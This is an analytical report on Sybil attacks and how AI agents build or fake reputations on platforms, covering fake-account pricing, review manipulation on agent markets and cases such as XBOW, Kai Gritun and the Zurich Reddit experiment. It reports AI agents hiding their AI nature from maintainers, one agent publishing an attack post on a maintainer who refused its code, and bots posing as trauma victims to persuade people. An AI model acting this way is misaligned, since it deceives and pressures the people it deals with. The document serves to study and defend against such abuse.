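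*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguishes an entity, meaning an actual participant, from the identities it presents to others. A remote system receives information only about the identities. If no trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity, two entities can directly prove they are distinct only by performing a task that one entity could not. For example, the system might send every identity a hard computational puzzle at the same moment and accept those that answer in time.

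A test that requires each identity to prove it has resources, such as computing power, must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If an old laptop can solve a puzzle within the time limit, an operator with a thousand times its computing power can present a thousand identities. The system must also test everyone at once. If it tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each test and create any number of identities.

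Requiring members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If each newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten fake accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. And if 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest participant can present a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities accepted.

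Douceur concludes that a system without an authority would need participants with nearly identical resources, simultaneous tests across the whole system, and a rule that more participants must vouch for each new identity than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale. AI agents make the first even less realistic. A person can fill in only so many registration forms in a day, but an agent is limited mostly by computing power, and some operators have far more of it than others.

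The proof doesn't cover a platform that acts as the authority for its own accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They could in principle limit each person or organisation to one account. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this, which in practice takes a manual or in-person process.

Many platforms avoid that work by relying on someone else's records, such as a telephone company's numbers. Douceur warned that an apparently unrelated change elsewhere can undermine this protection. His example was a file-storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so assumed that a central body would keep those addresses scarce. A privacy feature proposed for the next version of the internet protocol would have largely removed that scarcity.

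### What honest newcomers pay

A platform that can't distinguish a newcomer from a returning banned client must treat them alike. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the resulting loss. In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

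If names are permanent, the players can cooperate almost all the time by defecting only against those who misbehaved in the last round. If names are free, a player can defect and then return as a newcomer under a new name. Players can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers cooperate with established players even though those players often defect against them. This makes a new name worth less than an old one, so established players have a reason to protect theirs.

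The dues reduce the population's potential earnings by a fraction α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% if a tenth leave and 11% if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear most of the loss. On eBay, for example, a seller might post goods to an established buyer immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. An AI platform's low starting limits are dues of the same kind.

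Charging for each name would let players trust newcomers immediately, but no single fee suits everyone. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average and expects to earn about 10 by cooperating. A player with little money will pay at most 10 to join. A rich player who cares a hundredth as much about money experiences a fee of 100 as a loss of 1, which is what one defection gains, so only a fee above 100 will deter that player. Any fee that high excludes the poor player. On an AI platform, a fee high enough to deter a well-funded attacker would likewise exclude a student.

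Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once for a given community. They explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant seals a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym. The intermediary never learns the pseudonym, which protects the applicant's privacy. The scheme also makes a ban permanent, but someone still has to recognise a person who applies twice.

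In the model, each player uses one name at a time and pays new dues only after giving up the old name. An operator with many accounts has already paid the dues on the next name, so dues deter misuse only by making each name harder to acquire.

### The price of a thousand accounts

A waiting period adds almost nothing to that cost, because all the accounts can wait at the same time. Suppose an operator expects to lose one account a day on a platform with a thirty-day wait. If the operator opens one account every day, then after a month one account becomes ready each day while thirty others wait. If the platform extends the wait to a year, 365 accounts are waiting, and the operator starts eleven months later but still gets a new account every day. A longer wait raises the cost only if each waiting account ties up something scarce.

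On many online services, the scarce item needed to create fake accounts is a phone number that can receive a confirmation code. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge to receive these codes. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo identification rules. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

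Buyers don't always get a working account for the listed price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If buyers also had to pay for failed attempts, a $0.26 code would cost about $1.24 per working account from the first provider and $0.29 from the second. Most of the difference comes from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies their source, and many platforms block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards look much more like ordinary customers' numbers.

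A platform's own checks also seem to affect the price. The Jerusalem Post reports that an American number cost about $3 for use on WhatsApp and 8 cents for use on X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, suggests that stricter vetting may explain why numbers for messaging apps cost more. But even at $3 each, numbers for a thousand accounts would cost about $3,000, which is unlikely to deter someone with a valuable use for them.

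Prepaid tiers look far more expensive. On OpenAI's current ladder, a thousand accounts in the lowest paid tier require $5,000 in credit purchases, and a thousand in the top tier require $500,000. However, as OpenAI's *What is prepaid billing?* explains, the operator can spend that credit on API usage. If D is the required purchase per account, u the share of its value that the operator recovers and s the cost of signing up, the true cost of N accounts is:

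N × (D × (1 − u) + s)

An operator can recover value by using the credit for work it would have paid for anyway or by selling access. Okta, which sells identity software, describes a reseller that charges 5–15% of the official price for access to Claude through a pool of accounts. The table shows the cost of a thousand accounts with a phone code at $0.26 each. One column assumes the operator resells all the credit at 10% of its list price, and another assumes it uses 90% of the credit for its own work.

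| Tier for 1,000 accounts | Credit purchased | Cost if unused | Cost if resold at 10% | Cost if 90% is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5,000 | $5,260 | $4,760 | $760 |
| Launch | $100,000 | $100,260 | $90,260 | $10,260 |
| Grow | $500,000 | $500,260 | $450,260 | $50,260 |

An account listed at $500 can therefore cost a busy operator about $50. The operator still needs the full $500,000 upfront and a use for most of the credit, so those who want enormous amounts of output, such as distillers, save the most. The table leaves out payment cards, separate internet addresses and the work of making the accounts look unrelated, so actual costs would be somewhat higher.

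A fleet of low-tier accounts can also be cheaper than a single higher-tier account. Forty accounts in OpenAI's lowest paid tier would together get as many tokens per minute as one top-tier account, for $200 in credit instead of $500. But their combined monthly limit would be only $20,000, a tenth of the top-tier limit, so the fleet is cheaper only for short bursts.

Free credit can make new accounts profitable. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes an AI video company that offered free trials and received more than 105,000 automated registration attempts in a month. The attempts came from only 251 IP addresses, an average of more than 400 each, which should have made the campaign fairly easy to notice.

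Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* states that no deposit or purchase moves a client up a tier. Clients can request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. An operator who wanted to raise the limits of a thousand accounts this way would have to keep them all busy, which costs more than leaving them idle. This requirement would also be easy for distillers to meet, because they have work for every account.

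### Following the links between accounts

Some defences assume that fake accounts are easy to create and rely on links from honest participants. An operator can make any number of fakes and have them praise or pay one another, but can't get a link from an honest participant to a fake without that participant's cooperation. If there are few of these links, a system can limit how much trust passes through them.

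Suppose Ana and Carl are honest, and Ben controls many fake accounts. EigenTrust, a method designed for file-sharing networks, combines individual ratings into a single score for each participant. The score is the share of time an imaginary visitor would spend with that participant. The visitor starts with Ana or Carl, whom the system trusts from the outset. At each step, the visitor has an 80% chance of moving to someone the current participant trusts, chosen in proportion to that trust, and a 20% chance of returning to Ana or Carl.

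If Ana and Carl place 10% of their trust in Ben's group, and the group trusts only its own members, the visitor spends about 29% of the time among the fakes. Ben can't increase this share by adding fakes, because the same 29% would just be split among more accounts. But the share depends heavily on how much the honest participants trust the group. It would be 4% if they placed 1% of their trust there, and 55% if they placed 30%.

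SybilGuard screens newcomers by sending routes through a network of friendships. Each participant has fixed rules for which friend a route goes to next. Ana accepts a newcomer whose route crosses hers. Routes from Ben's fakes can reach Ana only through the links between Ben's group and honest people. Two routes that take the same link in the same direction follow the same path from there, so a thousand fakes can't produce a thousand different routes through one link. However many fakes Ben has, the number accepted is at most roughly the number of such links times the length of a route. With two links and routes of 50 steps, that is about 100.

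Maximum flow limits the amount at risk without trying to identify fake accounts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies it to payments between AI agents. In the paper's example, two links with a capacity of 10 each lead from honest agents to the attacker's group. If the capacities are in dollars, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any time. The attacker can create thousands of fakes and give each link between them a capacity of $1,000, but every payment from an honest agent to the group still has to cross one of the two original links.

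AgentValve reserves capacity along the whole path when an agent makes a payment. A good or neutral review releases that capacity for later payments, and a bad review removes it permanently. A malicious buyer could therefore also leave false bad reviews to use up the capacity between honest agents. The buyer must first gain capacity into the honest group by paying honest sellers. If paths have at most four links, each dollar paid this way lets the buyer destroy at most three dollars of honest capacity.

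In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, honest agents' exposure stayed within the limit. The system needs some honest participants from the start, and all new sellers, including honest ones, must pay one of these initial participants to get their first link.

All these methods become much weaker if honest participants readily link to fakes. In 2011, Yazan Boshmaf and colleagues tested this on Facebook by running about a hundred automated accounts for eight weeks and sending friend requests to strangers, who accepted up to 80% of the time. People were more likely to accept a request from an account that already shared friends with them, so each success made the next one easier. The experiment is old and the bots were crude by current standards, but it shows that a friendship link can be too easy to get to count as evidence of trust. A payment is better evidence because the honest participant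 gives something up to create the link.

AI agents also weaken the assumption that a name still refers to the same participant over time. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address what happens when an agent's code is replaced. An owner could build a good score with a careful agent and then run a different one under the same name.

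Trust graphs also suit some access tiers better than others. A $20 limit on losses is useful when the harm is an unpaid bill. The harm from a tier that unlocks exploit writing can't be split into small amounts like this, and one fake account with access may be all an attacker needs.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

Markets for AI agents have almost none of these defences. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents and publishing reviews of them on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent or review one. Zhang, Luo and Kate report that blockchain-based markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

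In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review under the standard on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 reviews. Many of the agents were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first put money into each reviewer's account and grouped reviewers with the same original funder. They then removed these groups' reviews.

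| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with reviews | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, had no reviews left. A shared funder doesn't prove shared control. Unrelated people may receive their first funds from the same exchange or sponsor, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. But the largest groups of reviewers moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

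Fake reviews can lower scores as well as raise them. Among agents that still had reviews after the flagged ones were removed, flagged reviewers had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average to 90 out of 100, because most agents have very few reviews. For example, an agent with one rating of 80 reaches 90 when someone adds a rating of 100. The standard also accepts scores far outside the usual range, so one review can outweigh a long record. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

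The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around the rule by opening another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of reviews on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, the median agent had received only $0.70 in payments, but that is 259 times the cost of a review that could change its standing. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether the manipulation caused financial losses, and with sums this small, any losses may have been slight.

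Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average score with the median, which a single extreme score can't move far. This would help agents with many reviews, but the average agent on Base has only about four, and an attacker could outvote those with five fake reviews for less than two cents. Their proposals to require evidence of a real transaction and to limit each principal's influence, however many accounts it has, should help more.

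### Making fakes pay honest sellers

Anduin, a rating system from the research arm of the payments company Circle, uses payments as that evidence. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the system on records from x402, which lets a program pay for a web service when requesting it. The data cover 157 days, 16 blockchains and 66 million payments, which total only $6.1 million because the median payment is one cent.

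Anduin gives each buyer its own ratings. It starts from the sellers that the buyer already pays, finds other customers of those sellers, and looks at where else they spend money. Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a familiar seller. Two other customers have also paid that seller, one $8 and the other $1, and each has paid the same amount to an unfamiliar seller. Anduin can rate the unfamiliar seller in three ways:

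- The maximum-flow rating is 4, because all trust has to pass through the buyer's own $4 payment.
- The summation rating counts the $4 separately for each of the other customers. The larger one contributes 4 and the smaller one 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified rating also counts the $4 twice, but lets the two customers share the resulting 8. The larger customer can use all of it, so the rating is 8.

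To get one of its own sellers a rating of 8, an attacker must have its fake accounts pay at least $8 to sellers that the buyer already uses. Payments between the fake accounts don't raise the rating any further, and neither does splitting the $8 among a thousand of them.

Ramji and colleagues calculated what it would cost to put a fake seller at the top of the recommendations for 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total. It would cost $8,259 with the amplified rating, or 20% of the buyers' spending, but $358 with collaborative filtering, the common method of counting how many customers two sellers share. The two methods were about equally accurate. Each method's top recommendation was the seller the buyer chose next for about 23% of buyers.

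The 20% figure applies only to first place across all 813 buyers. Getting into the top five would cost $1,661, or 4% of their spending. An attacker targeting only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, could take first place for $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The 813 buyers were a small minority of the 136,646 in the sample. Most of the 136,646 made no further payments in the following month, and a buyer with no history gets no ratings.

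The attacker may not lose all of this money either. Ramji and colleagues count payments to honest sellers as losses, but those sellers provide services in return. As with prepaid credit, an attacker who can use or resell the services pays less than the calculated price.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This was the most accurate measure they tested, and it put the right seller first for 25.5% of buyers. They left it out of their main cost estimates because they could not put a price on waiting. A fleet could produce such a record by making one tiny payment from each account every day.

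Anduin's guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any seller that the buyer already pays. An operator could break this assumption by running a cheap, useful service until the buyer became a customer. The operator's fake accounts could then pay that service, and the money would return to the operator, minus transaction fees.

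## Reputations that AI agents have earned on platforms for people

An AI agent can earn a good reputation without fake reviews by doing work that people want. Agents have done this on three platforms built for people, by looking for security flaws on HackerOne, writing code on GitHub and arguing with strangers on Reddit. The people who judged their work had no stake in the agents' success, so defences against fake praise and circular payments would not have flagged them.

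### How HackerOne scores its users

HackerOne connects companies with outsiders who look for security flaws in their systems. Each company runs a programme that lists the systems outsiders may test. Bug bounty programmes pay for valid reports, while vulnerability disclosure programmes usually don't. Every account starts with 100 points and gains or loses points as companies judge its reports, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*.

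| Outcome of a report | Reputation points |
|---|---|
| Triaged (the company accepts it as valid) or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was not yet public | +2 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 0 |
| Withdrawn by its author as not applicable | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average payment.

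An account can raise this total by submitting more reports, so HackerOne also calculates two averages, Signal and Impact. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact as the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50. Signal excludes duplicate, informative and withdrawn reports. An account has no Signal until companies have closed more than three of its reports.

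A passable Signal doesn't require great accuracy. If a share v of the counted reports is valid and the rest are "not applicable", then:

Signal = 7v − 5(1 − v) = 12v − 5

Signal is therefore zero or better once 42% of the counted reports are valid, and it reaches 1.0 at 50%.

These scores can give a user access to private programmes, which only invited users may see and test. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, a user needs an established reputation, a Signal of at least zero and no violations of the code of conduct to be eligible. HackerOne checks every day whether each private programme has received enough reports in the past 30 days, and invites more eligible users to those that haven't. A track record can therefore open this access tier without anyone reviewing an application, and the user gets permission to attack systems that are closed to the public. If a user's reputation falls,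 HackerOne limits how many reports the account can submit.

### XBOW's climb to first place

XBOW is an AI agent for penetration testing from a startup of the same name. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins quotes an early result: the company had submitted 65 reports since September 2024, 20 of them critical, and reached 11th place in HackerOne's US ranking. By June 2025, XBOW was first in that ranking. It also placed first worldwide for the second quarter, according to Waisman (2025) in *XBOW on HackerOne*.

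XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time it led the US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of 1,044 of them.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New or awaiting review | 158 | 15% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |

Companies rated the severity of 885 reports from the latest 90 days, almost ten a day. They rated 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. By XBOW's own figures, programme owners had accepted 433 reports, about two fifths of all its submissions. This doesn't support its claim that they confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

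HackerOne's scores would have shown little of this difference. If all 433 accepted reports kept their seven points and each of the 36 "not applicable" reports subtracted five, XBOW's Signal would have been about 6.1 out of 7. The 417 duplicate and informative reports don't count toward the average, even though someone at a company had to read most of them.

XBOW calls the agent fully autonomous, and it did find the flaws by itself, but people did much of the surrounding work. They built a system that ranked targets by how promising they looked, and they helped interpret each programme's rules. The company's security team reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, the founder, Oege de Moor, put the agent's false-positive rate between 0 and 10%, depending on the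 type of flaw. The record therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, which makes it weaker evidence of what the agent would submit alone.

The score is also weak evidence of whether XBOW kept to the rules, because reputation points depend on whether a reported flaw is valid, and an account earns none for staying within the limits that a company has set. One programme removed XBOW for using an automatic scanner, which that programme didn't allow. XBOW describes this as a minor misreading of the rules, and there is no reason to think otherwise.

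Observers disagree about how difficult the work was. Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact, and cited a score of around 17, which appears to be its Impact out of 50. A bounty somewhat below a programme's average earns 15 points, so 17 suggests mostly ordinary finds. Amélie Koran, a security specialist, described them as "surface material". De Moor disagreed, and XBOW's reports included a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 machines. Both assessments date from 2025, and models have become much better at this work since.

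XBOW worked in both public and private programmes. Its record probably got it into some of the private ones, although companies can also invite users by hand. The bounties came to less than the cost of running the agent, but the company also got a public test of its product, data for improving its models, and attention while it was raising money, which may have been worth more than the bounties. XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking in August 2025, saying it had proved its point.

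### What HackerOne changed

HackerOne had openly welcomed AI agents. Its rules from early 2025 let operators collect bounties on the usual terms, but made them responsible for their agents and required human experts to confirm each finding. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins advised companies that banned automated testing to reconsider the ban, and to judge reports by their quality rather than by how they were produced.

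After XBOW's success, HackerOne first changed its ranking. In August 2025, its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced that the leaderboard would separate individual researchers from AI-powered collectives. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) later set separate terms for accounts that take part commercially. These changes made the comparison fairer to individuals but did not limit what an agent could earn.

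The pressure came later, from many people using similar tools. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the surge in AI-driven reports to February 2026, about eight months after XBOW led the US ranking. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier. Several researchers often used AI tools on the same open-source code and reported the same flaws, a kind of waste that Signal does not count. HackerOne's own agents now close clear-cut reports, such as spam and duplicates, and process nearly half of all reports. Since the summer, users have had to pass an identity check before submitting to bounty programmes.

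Some projects responded by demanding a better track record. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, began requiring a Signal of at least 1.0. It then shut out new researchers who had no Signal and directed them to contact the security team through a chat service instead, according to an update to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). By the estimate above, an agent with XBOW's record would pass easily, while a skilled person who had just joined HackerOne could not submit a report there. The threshold filters out careless newcomers, but it also favors those who built a record earlier, including any agent that did so before the surge.

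When HackerOne applies a Signal requirement, it uses only the last 365 days of an account's Signal. An operator therefore has to keep working to maintain a score, which makes it harder to hold many accounts in reserve. But the extra work may be manageable for an agent that finds valid flaws with little effort.

Bugcrowd, a competing platform, put more weight on bad records. It bans accounts that submit ten or more invalid reports and slows submissions from accounts that perform poorly. It also introduced identity checks, partly because so many poor reports came from new accounts and people who rotated between accounts.

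### A GitHub contributor called Kai Gritun

GitHub hosts the code of many software projects. An outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code. Merged pull requests appear on the contributor's public profile, where future employers and other maintainers can see them.

A GitHub account named Kai Gritun appeared on February 1, 2026, and opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks, according to an investigation by the security company Socket reported in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026). Maintainers merged several of them, including changes to Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two established programming tools. The code met their standards, and the account answered their questions and revised its work. Neither its GitHub profile nor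 its commercial website disclosed that it was an AI agent.

The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its merged contributions as a credential, and accepted payment in cryptocurrency. In its email to Nolan Lawson, a maintainer who also works at Socket, the agent disclosed that it was an AI. Apostol describes the whole operation as free of human intervention, but outsiders can't easily verify that. Somebody presumably set up the agent and stood to receive the money, and it is unknown how closely that person supervised it.

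Apostol compares Kai Gritun with Jia Tan, the xz Utils attacker. Kai Gritun was much faster, at more than seven pull requests a day, but gained much less. It averaged barely one pull request per project, and Apostol mentions no project that let it add code directly, as Jia Tan eventually could. A profile like this may impress a potential client who sees a long list of well-known projects, but it should mean less to a maintainer deciding whether to hand over control of one of them.

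There is also no evidence that the agent meant harm. It fixed real problems and tried to sell its services, as many human freelancers do, though it left out a fact some maintainers would have wanted to know.

### Whether hiding AI use pays

Kai Gritun may have benefited from not disclosing that it was an AI agent. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that change the configuration of servers, networks and access permissions. They called an agent "disclosed" if its own account opened the pull request or if the description carried its signature. A "silent" agent worked through another account, usually a developer's, and left traces only in the individual changes.

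Maintainers merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of humans', but the agents' higher rate came from which projects they worked on. Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' pull requests 4.0 percentage points less often than humans'. When the type of change was also the same, silent agents did about as well as humans on most types of change, but maintainers were 8.4 points less likely to merge a disclosed agent's pull request than a human's.

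Prejudice against AI is only one possible explanation. A developer who submits an agent's work under their own name has probably checked it and can answer questions about it, while disclosed agents more often work alone. The method also counts as human any agent that leaves no traces. Still, agents and humans hardly differed on one measure of code quality. In 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, agents introduced potentially wasteful configurations 10.4% of the time and humans 10.3%.

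Operators who see these numbers have a reason not to disclose that they use an agent. A platform that relies on voluntary disclosure will have the least information about the operators who care most about their record, and rules that treat disclosed agents more harshly could make this worse.

Reviewers seem to distrust the credential that Kai Gritun was building, an active GitHub profile. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), only 23.4% of surveyed reviewers said that such a profile strongly affected how credible they found a newcomer's AI-written pull request. They gave more weight to what the newcomer did during the review, such as showing an understanding of the change and providing evidence of testing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most trusted AI-written pull requests less at the outset and wanted a person to take clear responsibility for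 them. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which may differ from what reviewers do, and the maintainers who merged Kai Gritun's work might have given the same answers.

Maintainers can also now infer less about a particular change from a known contributor's name. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) points out that a trusted developer may submit code that an agent wrote, while a stranger may submit an agent's code after checking every line. Maintainers can avoid this problem by reviewing the change itself, but that takes time that reputation was supposed to save.

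### How maintainers control who contributes

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the programming tools Vagrant and Terraform, released a system called Vouch in February 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that Hashimoto built it because AI had removed most of the effort that used to discourage worthless contributions. In a project that uses Vouch, people can contribute only after someone with standing in the project has vouched for them. Members can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can combine their lists so that a contributor trusted by one project doesn't have to start again at the next.

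Vouch makes an account harder to replace, because a banned contributor who returns under a new name has no one to vouch for them. How well it stops a patient agent depends on what members require before they vouch, which Hashimoto leaves to each project. A project that vouches for anyone after one good pull request would have admitted Kai Gritun within days. Other projects that use its list would then trust the agent too, though nobody there had looked at its work. Projects could limit the damage by accepting other projects' denunciations but deciding for themselves whom to trust.

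Maintainers can also block contributions from outsiders altogether. GitHub lets them disable pull requests or allow only existing collaborators to open issues (public bug reports and requests). In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Jeff Geerling, who manages more than 300 open-source projects, treats the option to disable pull requests as a sign of how bad things have become, since pull requests made GitHub popular. The database project SQLite already accepts only bug reports from outsiders, not code. An agent can't get past such a rule by building a reputation, but the rule also excludes talented newcomers.

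The AI agent project AutoGPT has stayed open to contributions but set conditions for each one. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes these conditions through an interview with Nicholas Tindle, an AutoGPT engineer. Contributors must fill in a template, include a test plan and write tests that cover enough of the code. AutoGPT now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, but Tindle still complains that many working changes don't fit the project's plans.

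A competent agent with bad intentions would pass these tests too. AutoGPT also requires contributors to sign a legal agreement through a web browser. Tindle uses this step to detect humans, because agents are bad at it and most maintainers would not want to give an agent that much access to their accounts. The requirement brings a person back into the process for now, but it relies on a weakness of current agents, and a signature doesn't show that the person has read the code.

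Agents may also put pressure on the people who refuse them. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, closed a clearly AI-generated pull request. The account behind it published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and later an apology. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thinks the agent could have done this on its own, but notes that its owner could easily have told it to. Volunteers who expect such attacks may find it easier to approve a contribution than to argue about it, and that approval would look like any other on the contributor's profile.

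### The Reddit experiment

On Reddit's r/changemyview, a discussion group with nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the group displays deltas as a mark of standing. The rules forbid undisclosed AI, but between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich broke that rule with 34 accounts to measure how persuasive AI could be.

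For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from the author's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content before the account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

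| Version | Share of comments that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Post only | 17% |
| Post and personal details | 18% |
| Trained on winning comments | 9% |
| Human comparison group | 3% |

The researchers calculated these rates from 478 posts, after discarding more than half of the posts they had answered because those had since disappeared. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported their later totals of 137 deltas and over 20,000 upvotes from 1,783 comments. That is a delta for 7.7% of all comments, which is lower than 17% but still well above the human rate.

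*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 12 deltas per account. That can't be true of all 34 accounts, since even six each would make 204, more than they earned in total. The range probably describes the 13 accounts still active at the end. The moderators listed those accounts in a post preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Reddit's automatic spam filters had hidden the other 21 from users.

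The filters stopped 62% of the accounts, but the experiment continued with the remaining 13. Reddit's management learned of it only afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The company had apparently treated the blocked accounts as ordinary spam and had not connected them with the others. In four months, no user of the group raised a concern that AI had written the comments.

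These accounts earned their reputation by both honest and dishonest means. Real users were free to withhold deltas and awarded them because they found the arguments convincing. But the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some kind of identity and 65% appealed to personal experience that the software could not have had. The deltas are therefore evidence that the accounts were skilled at persuasion, partly through lying about who was speaking.

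The researchers had no evident use for the accounts' reputation beyond collecting data. After they disclosed the experiment, Reddit banned all the accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Those penalties fell on identifiable people because the researchers had come forward, whereas an anonymous operator would have lost only the 34 accounts.

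### What useful work says about later conduct

| Case | Standing earned | Time taken | Human role | AI use disclosed | What it opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | First place in the US ranking | About nine months | Chose targets, reviewed every report | Yes | Probably private programmes |
| Kai Gritun | Merged code in several projects | Two weeks | Unknown | Not on GitHub | A credential for selling services |
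| Reddit accounts | 137 deltas, over 20,000 upvotes | Four months | Checked every comment | Only afterwards | No known privilege |

XBOW and Kai Gritun earned their standing through useful work, unlike the blockchain agents, whose ratings came mostly from suspected fake reviewers. Companies fixed 130 flaws that XBOW had found, and Kai Gritun slightly improved the code of several projects. A platform that blocked all such agents would lose this work. Their records are also accurate evidence that each agent, alone or with its human helpers, can do the job.

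XBOW's record even contains some evidence of good intent, because in 90 days it reported 54 critical flaws in large companies' systems that it could have exploited or sold. But HackerOne sees only the flaws that users choose to report. An operator who reported 54 flaws and kept the most valuable one secret would have the same record, and would know more about the companies' weaknesses than anyone else on the platform.

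Kai Gritun's record is weaker in this respect, because an ordinary bug fix gives the contributor little chance to do damage. Even a genuine reputation would do little to restrain an agent that could earn another in two weeks. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines this problem in markets for AI agents.

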